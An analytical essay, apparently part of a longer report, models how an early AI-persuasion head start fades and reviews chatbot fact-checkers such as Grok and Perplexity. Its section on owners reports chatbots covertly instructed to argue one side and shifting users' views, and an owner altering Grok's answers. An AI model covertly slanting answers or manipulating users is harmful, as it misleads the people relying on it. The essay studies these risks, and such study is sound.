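A simple model shows how much depends on the rate of fading. Each month, a side reaches a share *r* of the public and moves the people it reaches by *e* points on a 0 to 100 scale. A share *p* of all past effects survives from one month to the next. The newest month adds *re* points to average opinion, the month before still contributes *rep*, the one before that *rep*², and so on. After *L* months alone, the early side's lead is

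lead = *re*(1 − *p*^*L*) / (1 − *p*).

When an equally good rival enters, the two sides' new efforts cancel out. The old lead then shrinks by the factor *p* each month.

The table uses invented inputs. It assumes that the early side starts 12 months before its rival, reaches 5% of the public each month and moves those people by 10 points. The last column shows where the gap eventually settles if the rival can reach only 70% as many people.

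| Share surviving each month (*p*) | Lead after 12 months alone | 3 months after an equal rival enters | 12 months after | Permanent gap if the rival has 70% of the reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 points | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.33 | 1.19 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 4.60 | 3.94 | 2.48 | 3.00 |

If 60% of the effect fades each month, a year's head start has almost disappeared three months after an equal rival enters. If only 5% fades each month, more than half the lead remains a year after the rival enters.

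A lasting difference in reach affects the permanent gap, but the length of the head start does not. With *p* at 0.95, a side that had three months alone would lead by 1.43 points when the weaker rival entered, and its lead would then grow towards 3 points. A latecomer with 30% more reach would overtake a side that had a full year alone. That would take about two months if *p* is 0.4 and about a year and a half if it is 0.95.

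A reach of 5% a month is also a high assumption, because about 0.9% of the people Defend Our Courts texted in Wisconsin replied. At a reach of 1%, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large, and the year's lead would be between 0.17 and 0.92 points.

### How fast does persuasion fade?

Political conversations with AI fit the low value of *p* at first, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. The 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs fits the high value, because its effect had not measurably faded after two months. Written arguments can also have lasting effects. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an opinion piece moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month.

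But no single value of *p* describes political persuasion well. In the later British experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If *p* had been 0.4 throughout, only about 0.1 points would have remained after five months. The actual drop implies an average *p* of about 0.7 to 0.8. Most of the effect probably fades within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. If so, the side that started first would lose most of its lead soon after an equal rival entered but keep a little of it for months.

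Even a lead that fades quickly can matter if an election falls while it lasts. A party that wins office during its head start stays in office after voters' opinions have drifted back, and it can use its position to gain reach, which is the advantage that lasts in the model. But a long head start does not guarantee success. The Weimar government had near-exclusive access to political radio for years, and this did not keep the Nazis out of power.

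The model leaves out several things that would help the early side. People who change their minds may join a group whose members keep reminding them why they did, which raises *p*. A larger following can bring in money and new followers, which raises *r*. Practice can raise *e*, and distrust can lower the latecomer's *e*. Because the model uses only the product of reach and effect, a latecomer whose messages are 30% less persuasive faces the same permanent gap as one with 30% less reach.

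It also leaves out things that would help the latecomer. The early side may talk to the same willing people every month, and the tenth conversation presumably moves them less than the first. A latecomer can also copy methods that took its rival a year to find and aim its replies at the rival's weakest claims. Events such as a recession or a war can move opinion more than either side's chatbots do.

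### Warning people in advance

The side that starts first can also prepare people to resist its rival's arguments before they hear them. The psychologist William McGuire developed this idea, called inoculation, in the early 1960s. He gave people a weakened attack on something they believed, along with a rebuttal. They then resisted a stronger attack better than people who had only read arguments for their belief.

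AI can write such warnings. In a 2024 preprint, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested AI-written articles that warned Americans about five common election falsehoods. Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions* reports that the articles reduced belief in these falsehoods by an average of 0.5 points on a 10-point scale and increased confidence in elections. The articles worked on both Democrats and Republicans. The reduction is equivalent to about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the effect of a typical AI conversation, but an article can reach people who would never talk to a campaign's bot.

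These falsehoods were already common, so the researchers knew what to warn people about. A health agency preparing for a rumour that doesn't exist yet would have to guess its content or warn people about general tricks, such as fake experts. Some researchers teach these tricks through games in which the player produces fake news. In tests of one such game, Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the protection lasted for three months when researchers kept testing the players, but could fade within two months when they didn't. A side that starts early would therefore have to repeat its warnings.

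Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites survey experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. That doubt would help a movement that wants its followers to distrust everyone, but it would hurt a health agency that needs people to keep believing its accurate statements.

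Fringe groups can inoculate people too. A seller of fake cures might tell customers that doctors will call the product useless because drug companies pay them. When a doctor does call it useless, customers have already heard an explanation for the criticism.

### When leaders can choose how divided the public is

In the toy model, each side wants as much support as it can get. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) instead asks how much support a ruling elite would choose if it could pay to change public opinion. The elite needs a majority for the policy it prefers now, but it doesn't know which of two policies it will want later. Once the elite has moved opinion, it stays where the elite left it. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

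Kunievsky defines polarisation as how close opinion is to an even split, so a country divided 50–50 on a policy counts as maximally polarised even if the two halves get on well.

In this model, a single elite either leaves public opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because a divided public is cheap to tip either way if the elite changes its mind. Suppose that getting the right policy is worth 1 to the elite, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². The elite would then pay to move at most 20% of the public, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. If 80% of people opposed the policy it wanted, it would have to move 30%, so it would not try. If 55% opposed it, moving 5% would cost only about 0.06. When persuasion gets cheaper, a single elite reaches an even split faster.

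Two rival elites that take turns in power have a reason not to leave the public evenly split. In this version of the model, they always want opposite policies, though which policy each one wants still changes at random. If the public is evenly split, the next elite in power can get its way without persuading anyone. But if the first elite builds 70% support for a policy, its rival would have to move 20% of the public to overturn it, which at the prices in this example costs as much as the rival would gain. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". They are risky for the first elite because it may itself want the other policy by then.

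Cheaper persuasion makes it harder to build a majority that a rival can't afford to overturn. If the cost in this example fell to 4*x*², the rival could afford to move half the public, so only unanimous support would be safe. If it fell any further, no majority would be safe. Likewise, in Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, elites often leave a united public alone when persuasion is expensive, but when it is cheap, they can't deter each other and opinion converges on an even split.

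On this account, very cheap persuasion would help a latecomer if it eventually holds power. Kokotajlo expected ideological groups to use AI partly to make their own members harder to convert, which would strengthen locks. The two predictions differ because AI in Kunievsky's model only makes opinions easier to move. The model leaves out uses of AI that make opinions harder to move, such as a chatbot that reassures a believer every evening.

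The model is also a weak guide to the effects of a head start. In it, both elites have the same technology and alternate in power on a fixed schedule, so neither can get the tool first or use its time in power to cancel the next election. The model's case of cheap persuasion also still seems far off, because AI has done little to reduce the cost of finding people who are willing to talk.

### The chatbots people already use

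Barnes argued that the public would need truth-tracking assistants before powerful persuaders arrived. More than a billion people now use AI. Most of them did not adopt it for protection, but it might still protect them, since many can ask a general chatbot about a suspicious claim.

The best evidence comes from X, where people can tag Grok in a reply to a post and ask whether it is true. According to Indicator, "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, between February and September 2025. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, these chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

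Grok can help when people doubt true claims, a problem that most fact-checking ignores. In Wack and Warren's sample of requests from January and February 2026, Grok judged 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those true. Perplexity agreed with roughly four-fifths of a sample of Grok's verdicts. X's other system, Community Notes, lets users attach corrections to posts, but a note appears only if it calls the post misleading and enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were accurate, but X's rules prevented any of them from appearing under the posts.

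Grok also answers many more questions than Community Notes does. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about had a visible Community Note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note.

### How accurate are the answers?

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite later figures for 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By that measure, Grok is about as good as a second professional. The standard is weak, though, because the professionals disagreed on about two posts in five, and those posts may have no clear answer.

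When the two chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other called it false 13.6% of the time. The version of Grok available to developers through the API did better than the one that answers on X, which suggests that xAI could improve the public bot with technology it already has.

Results are worse for breaking news, when people most need help. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok gave some accurate answers during the 2026 war by citing professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April. In such cases the chatbot is passing on human fact-checks, so it can't help until someone has done them.

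A study of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims suggests the same thing. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models, working alone, struggled to choose the exact rating, out of six, that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim. They did better when researchers supplied selected evidence.

Chatbots also make errors when answering ordinary questions about elections. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Some errors were serious. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Gemini said health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising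 by 65–67%, when the average approved increase was about 22%. Others would hardly change a vote, such as Claude attributing two quotes to the wrong member of the Grijalva family. The 36% figure counts both kinds equally, and the companies have released newer models since that test.

### Do both sides trust the same checker?

A defence that only one party trusts would leave the other party's voters exposed. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. In their experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

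University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes older experiments, from 2020 and 2022, in which AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did. This advantage appeared mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both.

In Hegemann's newer and more hopeful study, Republicans saw invented posts containing real statements by Donald Trump. Labels from an AI fact-checker reduced their engagement with misleading posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers did. LSE USAPP blog (2025) contrasts this with a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots, but the studies also measured different things. Hegemann measured engagement, and someone can decide not to share a post they still believe.

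If conservatives trust an AI fact-checker more than a journalist, chatbots could protect people whom professional fact-checkers have failed to reach. This would only work if the chatbots stayed accurate even when their answers annoyed their owners or users.

### What an owner could do

Grok's owner, Elon Musk, publicly wrote "Shame on you, Grok" and called its sourcing terrible after the chatbot cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog he has sued, according to Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*. In 2025, Grok kept bringing up South Africa, which showed that someone with access could change its answers overnight.

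*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with chatbots for three minutes at a time. Some chatbots were told to argue for one side, and others were told only to stay on topic. Participants did not know which kind they had. The chatbots told to argue for one side moved people's positions by 10.6 percentage points more than the others. The others had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked models with strong political leanings.

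In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. That is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but a fact-checking bot whose owner wants to mislead users is more worrying. Users bring the subject to it and ask for a verdict, so the owner would only have to slant the answers.

There is little sign that this has happened on a large scale. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models 24,717 writing tasks each before the Swedish election of September 2026. Grok differed most from the others on subjects such as migration, crime and gender, but no model clearly favoured one party. Such tests could miss a change that a model's owner makes for only a week or on only one subject.

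Competition gives users some protection, because Grok's replies on X are public and anyone can compare them with Perplexity's. But a careful owner would avoid obvious changes, and a user can't easily check an answer that gives no source. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

Human checkers could provide another safeguard, but AI is taking over some of their work. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites evidence linking the launch of Grok and Perplexity on X to lower use of Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report from May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes. People still rate the notes, so an owner would find it harder to control this system than to change a chatbot's instructions.

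### Are these the filters that optimists wanted?

Barnes imagined filters that protect people from manipulation, whereas today's chatbots mostly help people who ask. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months on X. Grok usually replied within three minutes, but requests to verify a post typically came about six hours after the post appeared. The median reply got 44 views, and 76.8% of users asked Grok only one question. (Visible Community Notes were even slower, taking a median of 21 hours, but everyone who sees the post can read them.)

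Most people who see a false post never see Grok's answer to it. A chatbot could correct every person who asks and still barely change average opinion. Making the chatbot more accurate would not be enough to fix this. A platform would have to check popular posts without waiting for a request and show the results to everyone who sees those posts. That would also give the platform's owner more power over what people believe.

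Regular use may not teach people to protect themselves either. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites a study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation but gave people no lasting skill at recognising it. They would then need the chatbot's help again with the next false claim.

General chatbots are a useful but partial defence. They are already popular, they can confirm true claims as well as correct false ones, and their fact-checks work about as well as professional ones on people who read them. They would slow an early adopter most in public threads, where one sceptical reader can get an answer that others may see. They offer much less protection against a persuasive chatbot in a private conversation, because the user would have to become suspicious, copy its claims into another chatbot and believe the second one.
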